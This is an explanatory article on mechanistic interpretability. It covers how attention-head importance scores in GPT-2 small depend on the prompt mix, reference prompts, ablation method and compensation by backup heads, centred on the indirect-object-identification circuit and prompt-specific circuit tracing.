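# How attention-head importance scores change with prompt wording, names and task

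## Attention heads, ablation and the indirect-object task

An attention head is a unit inside a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. It reads information from earlier words of a text and adds a result to the model's representation of the current word. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute, often describe individual heads by function, such as copying names or detecting repeated words. Much of the evidence for these descriptions comes from ablation. A researcher disables the head, runs the model on a set of prompts and measures how much less strongly it favors the right answer. The average drop is the head's importance score. Because the score is an average over chosen prompts, it can change with the wording, names or task, and a description based on it may then fail on untested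 text.

Most of the evidence concerns GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, and one sentence-completion task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how the model does this task, and later work on head importance mostly starts from their account.

### What a head reads and writes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. It computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit of "Mary" is 1 higher than that of "John", the model gives "Mary" about 2.7 times the probability of "John", whatever the other logits are.

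The model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its own result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the vector into logits.

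Each layer of GPT-2 small contains twelve attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which processes each position separately. Only the heads move information from one position to another. A head computes a "value" vector from the residual stream at each token, takes a weighted average of those vectors, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the product to the stream at the current token. The weights, which form the head's attention pattern, depend on how well a "query" vector from the current token matches a "key" vector from each candidate token. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a large weight. Elhage and colleagues show that the heads in a layer work independently and that their outputs add up. A researcher can therefore remove one head's contribution without changing the other heads in that layer, although heads in later layers will receive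 a changed stream.

### Removing a head and measuring the effect

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a model might have to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where "Mary", the indirect object (IO), is the natural next word. "John" is the subject (S), and S1 and S2 are its first and second occurrences.

The usual performance measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer it to the alternatives. A component that raises both logits equally leaves the difference unchanged, so the measure isolates the choice between the names from the general expectation that some name comes next. It is also nearly linear in the residual stream, which lets researchers divide it among the heads that contributed. However, the difference can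 also grow because the logit of the wrong name fell, so they advise checking the two logits separately.

Zero ablation disables a head by replacing its output with zeros. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy, perhaps because later components rely on the head's average output as a constant. Mean ablation instead replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts. The choice of reference prompts affects what information the ablation removes. If they have the same sentence frames but three unrelated names, mean ablation removes the information that the name was "Mary" but keeps the information that a name belongs there.

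Activation patching replaces a head's output with its output from a run on another prompt. For IOI, a researcher might run the model on the same sentence with three unrelated names, save the head's output and insert it into the run on the Mary-and-John sentence. If the logit difference falls, the original output was necessary there. Patching from the intact prompt into the altered one instead tests whether the head alone is sufficient to restore the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that these are different tests. The first misses a head if another head can produce the answer without it, and the second misses a head that works only in combination with another.

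Path patching is narrower because it lets the replaced output reach only a chosen destination, such as the logits or the query of one later head. Wang and colleagues rerun the original prompt with the sending head patched and all other heads frozen at their original outputs. They record what the destination receives, then insert it into a final run. The change in the logit difference measures the effect of "Mary" and "John" on the answer along that route alone.

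For ordinary ablation, the importance score of a head $h$ over a set of prompts $D$ is

$$I(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\mathrm{LD}(x) - \mathrm{LD}_{-h}(x)\right],$$

where $\mathrm{LD}(x)$ is the logit difference of the full model on prompt $x$ and $\mathrm{LD}_{-h}(x)$ is the logit difference with the head ablated. A positive score means that the head helped on average. A negative one means that the model did better without it.

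### Circuits and estimated scores

Researchers usually study heads as parts of a circuit. They describe the model as a graph whose nodes are components, such as heads and MLPs, and whose edges are the connections that carry one node's output to a later node's input. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that, by hypothesis, carries out a task. To test the hypothesis, they ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the model's performance survives, which is the circuit's faithfulness. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, put this on a common scale:

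$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}.$$

Here $m$ is the circuit's performance, $b$ is the full model's performance on the original prompts, and $b'$ is the full model's performance on altered prompts that call for a different answer. A value of 1 means the circuit matches the full model. Wang and colleagues used a simpler version, the circuit's average logit difference divided by the full model's.

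Testing every edge by patching is slow, since each test takes a separate run and GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced for finding circuits, estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. If $z$ is a node's output on the original prompt and $z'$ its output on the altered one, the estimated effect of patching an edge is

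$$(z' - z)^\top \nabla L,$$

where $L$ is the performance measure (or its negative, as a loss) and $\nabla L$ is its gradient at the receiving end of the edge, the rate at which $L$ changes with the input there. The same formula works for whole heads. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applies it to components and sums over token positions to get one score per head.

The estimate assumes that the measure changes linearly, but often it doesn't. Syed and colleagues compared estimated with true patching effects on a task of completing Python documentation strings and found a weak match ($R^2 = 0.27$), with estimates too large by a factor of about two. Hanna and colleagues' variant, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over several points (they used five) on the line between the two prompts' embeddings. This helps when the measure is flat near the original prompt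 but the full replacement would change it a lot. EAP-IG scores correlated with true patching effects at above 0.8 on all six tasks they tried. On IOI, however, with the logit difference as the measure, circuits found with EAP or EAP-IG levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits found with real patching passed 0.8. An EAP ranking of heads on IOI prompts is therefore rougher than an ablation ranking, even when the prompts stay the same.

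Researchers often compare two circuits, or two lists of important heads, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of items in both sets divided by the number in either. Two lists of 20 heads that share 10 have an index of 10/30, or one third. The index does not show whether the shared parts do the same work. Hanna and colleagues found an index of 0.58 between the nodes of a circuit for naming a capital's country and one for naming a word's category. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task.

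### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, with names from a list of 100 English first names and places and objects from a hand-made list of common words. Each name, place and object is a single token, so that positions line up when the researchers average over prompts. The templates are very similar. Thirteen lead up to the recipient with some form of "give", and the other two with "said to". Each template comes in two name orders. ABBA prompts put the indirect object first, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and BABA prompts put the subject first, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to".

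Over 100,000 of these prompts, GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The mean probability of the correct name was only 49%, because other words take up much of the rest. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) ran its own IOI prompts on the same model and reported an accuracy of 79.7%. That figure is probably lower than 99.3% partly because "Mary" had to be more probable than every other word in the vocabulary, not just "John".

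One simple way to solve the task is to find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues argue that 26 of the model's 144 heads implement this procedure, and sort them into seven classes. In their notation, 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, with both counts starting from zero.

| Class | Heads | Proposed role in IOI |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about S1 onto the token after it |
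| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from S2 back to S1 and signal that the name has occurred before |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Produce the same signal by attending from S2 to the token after S1 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Pass the signal to the last token and turn the name movers' attention away from the subject |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend from the last token to the remaining name and raise its logit |
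| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | Take over name moving when the regular name movers are ablated |

"Interpretability in the Wild" found the heads by working backwards from the output. Path patching to the logits identified the name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, whose replacement sharply lowered the logit difference, and heads 10.7 and 11.10, whose replacement raised it. Path patching to the name movers' queries then identified the four S-inhibition heads. Patching all four at once shifted the name movers' attention from the indirect object towards the subject. Going back one step further, to the values that the S-inhibition heads read, led to the duplicate token and induction heads.

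A further experiment separated two kinds of information in the output of the S-inhibition heads: which name to avoid, and which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from sentences where one signal was original and the other random or reversed. The logit difference came out at roughly

$$2.31\,S_{pos} + 0.99\,S_{tok},$$

where each variable is 1 for an original signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $S_{tok}$ is 0 for a random name. Position therefore counts for more than twice as much as the identity of the name. This is a reason to expect that the order of the names in a sentence could affect the heads' scores, quite apart from which names they are.

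To test the full account, the team mean-ablated everything outside the circuit except the MLPs. The average logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. This figure is weaker evidence than it appears, because a smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, was about as faithful. A search for damaging combinations also found sets of heads whose removal made the logit differences of the circuit and the full model differ by up to 3.09, nearly the whole original logit difference, so the circuit must be missing something that the model can use. The heads also do not do the task alone, since ablating every MLP after the first layer turned the logit difference negative, to −1.1. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) later showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the 87% figure depends on the details of the ablation.

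IOI nevertheless remains a standard test case. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) uses the published circuit to test a theory about how models compensate for ablation, because earlier work had already established each head's role. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, reproduced the circuit in the larger GPT-2 medium, except that its negative mover head attends only to S2 and suppresses the subject, while those in GPT-2 small attend to all the names. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differed from one another only in random seed. All six were between 98.9% and 99.8% accurate on IOI, but GPT-2 small needed three heads to carry the answer and each of the others needed two. A list of important heads is therefore specific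 to one trained network and does not follow from the task or the architecture.

### What a claim about a head's role adds

Calling head 9.9 a name mover is a much broader claim than an ablation result supports. The result shows only that removing the head lowered the logit difference by some amount, with a given replacement for its output and on a given set of prompts.

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes which parts of a network matter for a behaviour from what those parts compute, and path patching identifies only the former. A large drop in the score could mean that a head copies the name it attends to, or only that it lowers the subject's logit. To distinguish such cases, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name token, passed it through the head's value and output matrices as if the head attended only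 to that token, and checked whether the name was among the top five output tokens. It was in more than 95% of cases for each name mover, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The other addition is the range of prompts a label covers. The label "name mover" doesn't include a list of templates, but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues treat the dataset as part of the definition of the behaviour, and Heimersheim and Nanda hold that patching results support no conclusion outside the prompts used. Wang and colleagues did test some heads more widely, on random tokens repeated in the same order. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 again attended to earlier copies of the current token, as expected from their role. Head 0.10, from the same class, did not stand out on this test. On ordinary web text, it mostly attended to the current token, and attended to an earlier copy when that token was a repeated name, so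 "duplicate token head" is too broad a label for it.

Labels can also be too narrow, or true in only one setting. Induction heads are so named because they help a model continue a repeated sequence. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 do that on random tokens, but in IOI their output marks the position of the subject. Head 10.7 was first described as a negative name mover. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* now lists it, after work by McDougall and colleagues, as a copy-suppression head, a label that isn't limited to names. If 9.9 is a name mover, it should copy the name it attends to in a news report or a letter as well as after "John gave a drink to", and an ablation score from the fifteen templates cannot show whether it does.

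## What an importance score averages over

An importance score depends on two sets of prompts: those on which a researcher tests the model, and those that supply the replacement for the head's output. With both written into the formula, the score is

$$I(h; D, R) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\mathrm{LD}(x) - \mathrm{LD}_{h \leftarrow R}(x)\right].$$

$D$ is the prompt distribution, which covers the test prompts and how often each kind occurs, and $R$ is the reference distribution. $\mathrm{LD}_{h \leftarrow R}(x)$ is the logit difference on prompt $x$ when a value computed from $R$ replaces the output of head $h$. In mean ablation, that value is the head's average output over $R$. In resample ablation, it is the head's output on one prompt drawn from $R$, so the score also averages over the draws. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, use nearly the same definition, averaging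 over pairs of one prompt on which the behaviour occurs and one reference prompt.

### The mix of prompts

When $D$ contains several types of prompt, such as different templates or name orders, the score is a weighted average of the scores for each type:

$$I(h; D, R) = \sum_t w_t\, I_t(h).$$

Here $w_t$ is the share of prompts of type $t$, and $I_t(h)$ is the head's score on those prompts alone. Whoever builds the dataset sets the weights, often by including equal numbers of each type.

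The weights in the average can decide which head ranks higher. In an invented example, ablating head A lowers the logit difference by 2.0 on ABBA prompts and does not change it on BABA prompts, while ablating head B lowers it by 0.9 on both.

| Share of ABBA prompts | Score of head A | Score of head B | Higher-ranked head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.9 | A |
| 45% | 0.9 | 0.9 | Tie |
| 40% | 0.8 | 0.9 | B |

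The model is the same in every row. A matters a great deal on half of the prompts and not at all on the rest, but a reader who sees only the top row might conclude that A matters slightly more than B for the task.

Rare types of prompt have little effect on an average score. Only two of the fifteen IOI templates end in "said to". If all fifteen are equally common, a hypothetical head that scores 3.0 on those two templates and 0 on the rest has an average score of 0.4.

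Evidence suggests that types of prompt really do differ. When Miller and colleagues tested the published IOI circuit separately on the two name orders, its faithfulness was systematically higher on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts, so the familiar 87% figure applies to a particular mix of the two. They measured the circuit as a whole, so the result does not show which heads account for the gap. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) go further in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, arguing that one model uses different circuits for different templates of the same task.

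Effects with opposite signs can also cancel. A head with an effect of +1.5 on half of the prompts and −1.5 on the other half scores zero, the same as a head that does nothing. Kramár and colleagues reduce this risk by taking the absolute value of each prompt pair's estimated effect before averaging, which would give this head a score of 1.5. But this discards the sign, which distinguishes a name mover from a negative name mover, and random variation no longer averages out. A head that does nothing, but whose measured effect alternates between +0.2 and −0.2, would score 0.2. Reporting the scores for each type of prompt separately avoids both problems, as long as the effect does not also change sign within a type.

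### Averaging percentages

Researchers often express an effect as a share of the model's original logit difference. There are two ways to average such shares over prompts, and they can give very different results. Suppose that on one prompt the full model's logit difference is 4.0 and ablating a head lowers it by 1.0, while on another the logit difference is only 0.2 and ablation removes all of it. The losses are 25% and 100%, so the mean of the ratios is 62.5%. The ratio of the means, which is the average drop divided by the average baseline, is 0.6/2.1, or 28.6%.

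The ratio of the means is itself a weighted average of the individual ratios. If $b_i$ is the baseline on prompt $i$ and $d_i$ is the drop,

$$\frac{\sum_i d_i}{\sum_i b_i} = \sum_i \frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}\cdot\frac{d_i}{b_i}.$$

The ratio of the means therefore gives the first prompt 95% of the weight and the second 5%, whereas the mean of the ratios weights them equally. This difference can reverse the ranking of two heads. A second head with a drop of 2.0 on the first prompt and none on the second scores 25% by the mean of the ratios, well below the first head, but 47.6% by the ratio of the means, well above it.

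On one fixed set of prompts, the ratio of the means ranks heads in the same order as the raw score, because it divides every score by the same number. That divisor changes between sets of prompts. If ablating a head lowers the metric by 1.0 under two wordings whose baselines are 4.0 and 2.0, its raw score stays the same but its share of the baseline doubles from 25% to 50%. Whether the head became more important depends on whether "important" refers to the raw score or the share.

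Wang and colleagues computed their 87% as a ratio of means. When Miller and colleagues instead took the ratio for each prompt and then averaged, they got substantially higher percentages. A few prompts had ratios in the tens of thousands of percent, and the interquartile range (the middle half of the prompts) was as wide as 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

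Wu and colleagues think that most of this variation is harmless. Their measure, unfaithfulness, is the distance of the faithfulness ratio from 1. The ratio's denominator, $Q$, is the change in the full model's performance between the altered prompt and the original. The extreme values remained even when they searched for a separate circuit for every prompt, so that no circuit was a compromise between prompts. In a subject-verb agreement task, where GPT-2 small chooses between singular and plural verbs, most prompts from one template had low unfaithfulness with 826-edge circuits, but one reached about 20. For that prompt, unfaithfulness was 0.267 with a 31-edge circuit but around 80 with some larger ones.

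The worst values mostly came from prompts with $Q$ close to zero. Without the division, the gap between circuit and model tended to be larger when $Q$ was larger. A very bad percentage can therefore come from a small absolute error. In the example above, if the second baseline were 0.02 and ablation still lowered the logit difference by 0.2, that prompt's loss would be 1,000% and the mean of the ratios would jump to 512.5%. The ratio of the means would rise only from 28.6% to 29.9%.

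A small denominator does not fully explain the pattern. Wu and colleagues found that edges' contributions shrink unevenly when the response is weaker, which they call selective contribution scaling. The most important edges contribute much more on a prompt with a strong response than on one with a weak response, while the many minor edges contribute only slightly more. If every edge's contribution shrank in proportion to $Q$, a circuit would capture the same share of a weak response as of a strong one, and the ratio would not change.

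Suppose that on a strong prompt, the edges in a circuit contribute 3.6 and all the others 0.4, so the circuit captures 90% of the total. On a weak prompt, the same edges contribute 0.2 and the others 0.2, so it captures 50%. The circuit misses less in absolute terms on the weak prompt (0.2 against 0.4) but looks far worse as a percentage. The correlations behind this explanation held up well for GPT-2 small and the similarly sized Pythia-160M on the tasks of subject-verb agreement, IOI and choosing a later year.

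Because of this, Wu and colleagues recommend the ratio of the means. It also matches discovery algorithms, which add up edge scores over prompts before choosing a circuit. The recommendation is sound for judging a circuit on one dataset, but less helpful for finding out whether a head matters under unfamiliar wording. The ratio gives almost no weight to prompts on which the model only weakly prefers the right answer, and those may be the prompts of interest. Near-zero denominators seem unlikely to explain the spread in faithfulness among ordinary IOI prompts. GPT-2 small almost always prefers the right name, on average by a wide margin, so most baselines are probably well above zero, yet the middle half of the faithfulness values covers a wide range.

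### What the reference prompts leave in place

Mean ablation removes only the information that varies within $R$. Information that is the same in every reference prompt stays in the average and goes back into the model.

For IOI, Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to", instead of the IOI prompts themselves. Every IOI prompt contains a repeated name, and a duplicate token head signals that repetition. The head's average output over IOI prompts would still carry the signal, so ablating the head would remove too little and its score would be too low. In the three-name prompts, no name is the obvious answer and none occurs twice, so the average lacks the signal.

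They also computed a separate average for each template. The same token position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another, so an average over both would fit neither sentence. Averaging within a template keeps the grammatical role constant, but it also preserves everything else that is constant within the template, including the choice between "gave" and "said". If a head helps by reading that verb, this kind of ablation leaves its contribution intact. These scores can differ between templates, but they don't measure how much a head contributes by reading the wording that distinguishes one template from another.

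The number of reference prompts also matters. Wang and colleagues used around seven per template. Miller and colleagues found that the measured faithfulness of the IOI circuit rose steadily as they enlarged the reference set. One likely reason is that an average over a few prompts still contains traces of their names, which can push the model towards particular wrong answers.

Miller and colleagues demonstrate the general point on a Tracr model, a tiny transformer whose weights are compiled from a program, so researchers know what each part does. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". Its working attention head uses only positional information from the input, which is the same for every text of a given length. Resample ablation replaces that information with an identical copy, so the connection from the input to the head appears unnecessary.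 Zero ablation destroys the information, so the connection appears essential. Both results are correct, but the first tests whether the head depends on information that varies between texts, while the second tests whether it depends on any information from the input. Three circuit-finding algorithms had earlier seemed to fail on this model because they used resample ablation, or an approximation to it, while the reference answer assumed zero ablation. All three recovered the circuit perfectly once the ablation methods matched and each algorithm worked at the level of edges.

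When two wordings are compared, $R$ usually changes along with $D$, because the reference prompts reuse the test sentences with other names, so a difference in scores can come from either change. Building both reference sets by the same rule, with the same number of prompts in each, at least removes the avoidable differences between them.

### Lining up token positions

Some scores treat a head as a single unit over the whole prompt, and others record its effect at each token position. Position matters in IOI because different classes of head act at different tokens. The names, places and objects are each one token long, so positions line up within a template, but they don't line up across templates. Position 9 may hold the second mention of the subject in one template and "the" in another, so a score for position 9 averaged across templates combines unrelated roles and obscures an effect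 that is clear within each template.

Adding the scores over all positions avoids having to line them up but introduces two other errors. An edge with a large positive effect at one position and a large negative effect at another can total near zero, and an edge with a small effect at many positions can outrank one with a large effect at a single position. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) measured both errors for edges in GPT-2 small on IOI in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*.

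The cancellation was measured by ranking the edges twice with edge attribution patching. One ranking summed the scores over positions before taking absolute values, and the other took absolute values first. Among the top 1% of edges, 17.1% differed between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% when the method stayed fixed and only the sample of prompts changed. A similar test for overrated edges gave 17.5%, against 3.6% for new samples. Both problems were smaller in the top 10% of edges, where about 12% differed. These are estimated scores for edges, not ablation scores for heads, so the size of the error may not carry over, but a sum over positions can hide opposite effects in either case.

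There are three ways to align positions across prompts. A dataset built from a single template aligns them fully but tests only one wording. Wang and colleagues aligned them partially, using five roles found in every template: the indirect object, S1, the token after S1, S2 and the last token. Haklay and colleagues generalise this with a schema, which divides each prompt into labelled spans. In prompts about how long an event lasted, "war" and "Black Plague" would both be labelled "Subject", despite having different numbers of tokens. They add up the edge scores within each span, then average over prompts. Circuits found with schemas gave a better trade-off between size and faithfulness than circuits that ignored position, and schemas written by a language model worked about as well as those written by people.

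Schemas let researchers compare prompts of different lengths, which any test of varied wording has to do. They still require every prompt to have the same spans in the same order, so a paraphrase that moves the recipient to the front of the sentence would not fit.

### Disagreement between ablation methods

Even when $D$ and $R$ are fixed, the scores depend on the ablation method. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage from an ablation into two parts, deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information that the component carried about the prompt, and it is usually the only part that researchers want an importance score to measure. Spoofing is the harm caused when the replacement inserts misleading information, for example by making the model process the prompt as if it contained a different name, or by producing a combination of signals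 that never occurred in training.

Their proposal, optimal ablation, replaces the output with the constant $a^*$ that does the least damage on average:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[\mathcal{L}\big(M_a(x), M(x)\big)\right].$$

$M(x)$ is the full model's prediction, $M_a(x)$ is its prediction with the constant $a$ in place of the component's output, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart they are. A constant contains no information about the particular prompt, so using one removes all the information the component's output carried about that prompt. Zero, mean and resample ablation also remove all of this information, and they can never do less damage than replacing the output with $a^*$. Any additional damage they do must therefore come from spoofing.

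Li and Janson compared six methods on the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, using IOI prompts. They consider counterfactual ablation, a form of activation patching, the best of the earlier methods when suitable prompts exist.

| Method | Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Optimal-ablation effect as a share of this method's effect (median component) |
|---|---|---|---|
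| Zero | Zeros | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | Average over IOI prompts | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | Output on another IOI prompt | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Counterfactual mean | Average over prompts with distinct names | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Optimal | The least damaging constant | 0.907 | 100% |
| Counterfactual | Output on the same sentence with distinct names | 1 | 88.9% |

For the median component, zero ablation gave an effect about nine times as large as optimal ablation, and mean ablation gave one about three times as large. Both also ranked components differently from optimal ablation, zero ablation most of all. But optimal ablation is not a neutral standard for comparing prompts, because its replacement constant depends on $D$ and so changes with the set of prompts. It also measures the distance from the full model's predictions, and that distance can grow without any change in the preference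 for "Mary" over "John".

Tests of whole circuits are also sensitive to the ablation method. Miller and colleagues listed six choices in an ablation experiment, including the type of component, the replacement value and the token positions, and found that seven published studies had used seven different combinations. On the IOI circuit, resample ablation gave lower faithfulness than mean ablation, although the difference was not statistically significant for edges. Ablating edges instead of whole heads gave substantially higher faithfulness. Ablating edges at specific token positions, the version closest to the published hypothesis, gave a median faithfulness well over 100%. Comparing scores from two papers therefore can't show much about the effect of wording unless both papers used the same method.

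### Compensation by other heads

A small score need not mean that a head does little. When a researcher ablates a head, later heads may respond by doing some of its work. The score then measures

$$I(h) = \text{direct contribution} - \text{compensation},$$

and it can be close to zero when both terms are large.

Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once. Although these heads have the largest positive direct effects on the answer, the logit difference fell by only 5%, or about 0.18. Heads that had contributed little compensated for much of the loss. The two negative name movers also lowered the correct answer's logit by less than before, and one of them, head 10.7, began to raise it. The backup name movers are the eight strongest of the newly active heads that did not already belong to another class.

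Four of those eight heads behave much like regular name movers. Two attend equally to the indirect object and S1 and copy both. Head 11.2 attends more to S1 and mainly raises the subject's logit, and head 9.7 attends to S2 and writes negatively. Because the heads behave so differently, they may not compensate equally well on all prompts.

Ordinary ablation scores mostly miss the backup heads while the model is intact. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the 141 heads in GPT-2 small other than the three name movers and tested whether the eight backups ranked highest. It measured this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Ablating one head at a time gave an AUC of 0.60, not much better than the 0.5 expected by chance. Scoring heads by how much their importance grew after the name movers were removed gave 0.94. The second method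 works only if the researcher already knows which heads to remove first.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also reports compensation in the Pythia, OPT and Llama families. The experimenters removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, one after another from Pythia-410M. As they did so, the backup heads contributed more, and the copy-suppression heads, which lower the logits of tokens that the model would otherwise copy, almost stopped suppressing. Both changes support the original answer, so they make the removed heads look less important than they were.

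Gradient-based estimates are especially unreliable when a component's direct effect and its effect through later components nearly cancel. Kramár and colleagues point out that a small error in estimating either effect can then make the estimated total orders of magnitude too small. They correct for this by recomputing the estimate repeatedly, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, so that the cancellation cannot persist in every estimate.

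A head's ablation score can change between prompts because other heads compensate more or less for its removal, even if its own contribution stays the same. Suppose a name mover adds 2.0 to the logit difference under two wordings, but when it is ablated, backup heads restore 0.5 under the first and 1.8 under the second. Its ablation score falls from 1.5 to 0.2, although it copies the name equally well in both. Measuring its direct effect by path patching alongside the ablation score would show that the compensation changed and the head's contribution did not.

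## Tracing single prompts: sentence wording and name order

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced IOI prompts separately in three models instead of averaging over them. Their method, ACC++, builds a circuit for one prompt from one forward pass. It needs no reference prompts, so differences between two wordings can't come from a change in the reference distribution. ACC++ explains why each head attends where it does, but it doesn't measure how much the logit difference falls without that head.

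### How ACC++ traces a circuit

ACC++ begins with one head and one pair of tokens, such as head 9.9 attending from the final "to" to "Mary". The token that attends is the destination $d$, and the token it attends to is the source $s$. Before softmax turns the scores into attention weights, the head's score for this pair is

$$A'_{ds} = (x^d)^\top \Omega\, x^s, \qquad \Omega = W_Q W_K^\top,$$

where $x^d$ and $x^s$ are the residual streams at the two tokens, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce the head's queries and keys. A singular value decomposition splits $\Omega$ into simple parts, so that

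$$A'_{ds} = \sum_k (x^d \cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k \cdot x^s).$$

Each part pairs a direction $u_k$ at the destination with a direction $v_k$ at the source, and $\sigma_k$ sets the weight of a match between them. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such pairs.

Because the residual stream is a sum, the score splits further, into what each earlier component contributes along each direction. One component writing in one direction is a candidate signal. ACC++ then looks for the candidates that the head's attention depended on:

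1. It calculates how much each candidate adds to the head's score for every token that the destination could attend to.
2. It ranks the candidates by their effect on the attention weight of the chosen source token.
3. It removes the top candidate, recalculates the weight, and continues down the ranking until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals.

The search runs once for signals at the destination and once for signals at the source tokens.

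The ranking has to allow for competition between tokens. A candidate that adds the same amount to every token's score changes no attention weight at all. Franco and colleagues therefore score candidate $i$ with integrated gradients:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = \int_0^1 p_s(t)\Big(C_{is} - \sum_j C_{ij}\,p_j(t)\Big)\,dt.$$

Here $C_{ij}$ is what candidate $i$ adds to the score of token $j$, and $p_j(t)$ is the attention weight on token $j$ when all scores are multiplied by $t$. The bracket is what the candidate adds to the chosen token's score minus the attention-weighted average of what it adds to all tokens' scores.

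The threshold for IOI is $2.5/n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens the destination can attend to. This is 2.5 times the weight each token would get if attention were spread evenly, or about 0.16 for 16 tokens. Franco and colleagues chose the multiple from the distribution of attention weights in their data and describe it as a heuristic.

ACC++ builds a circuit backward from the components that act directly on the correct name's logit. It finds the signals behind each head's attention, traces them to the components that wrote them, and repeats this until nothing remains to trace. It can trace a signal to an MLP, but it can't identify what caused the MLP to write it. An average IOI circuit in GPT-2 small has 85 nodes and 154 edges, compared with 205 and 639 for the previous version of the method. The same head can appear several times in a circuit, at different tokens. Removing the signals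 also changed IOI performance much more than removing random ones did, so they affect the answer as well as the attention.

### Grouping circuits by name order and wording

Franco and colleagues crossed the two name orders, ABBA and BABA, with 15 surface templates. They used 100 prompts for each combination, 3,000 in all, and traced the ones that each model answered correctly. The surface templates vary the opening and the connecting words. In one, two people "were commuting to" a place, and in another, two friends found an object there. All of them introduce the names as a pair joined by "and", and almost all end with someone giving something, so the wording varies only within a narrow range.

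To compare circuits, the team wrote each one as a set of edges labelled with directions, such as "head 8.6 to head 9.9 along direction 12". The distance between two circuits was 1 minus the Jaccard index of their sets. A clustering algorithm then repeatedly merged the two groups with the smallest average distance between them.

In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by name order into an ABBA cluster and a BABA cluster, with no clear subgroups by surface template. In Pythia-160M, they formed many small clusters that followed the surface templates, with little sign of a consistent split by name order. In Gemma-2 2B, a larger model from Google, the ABBA and BABA circuits tended to separate, but without a sharp boundary, and several clusters mixed both name orders and templates. Franco and colleagues suggest that Gemma responds to finer details of the prompt that neither name order nor template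 captures.

The team also ran the comparison with circuits described only as sets of components (GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLPs) and as sets of edges without directions. The templates generally separated better with more detailed descriptions. A list of important heads is as coarse as the component sets, so two wordings can give similar lists even if the heads exchange different information.

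One limitation of the method is that the Jaccard index gives marginal and crucial signals equal weight. Another is that the threshold depends on the number of tokens, which changes with the surface template but not when two single-token names swap places. The threshold could therefore explain some of the grouping by wording in Pythia. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because GPT-2 small did not group by wording with the same templates and threshold rule.

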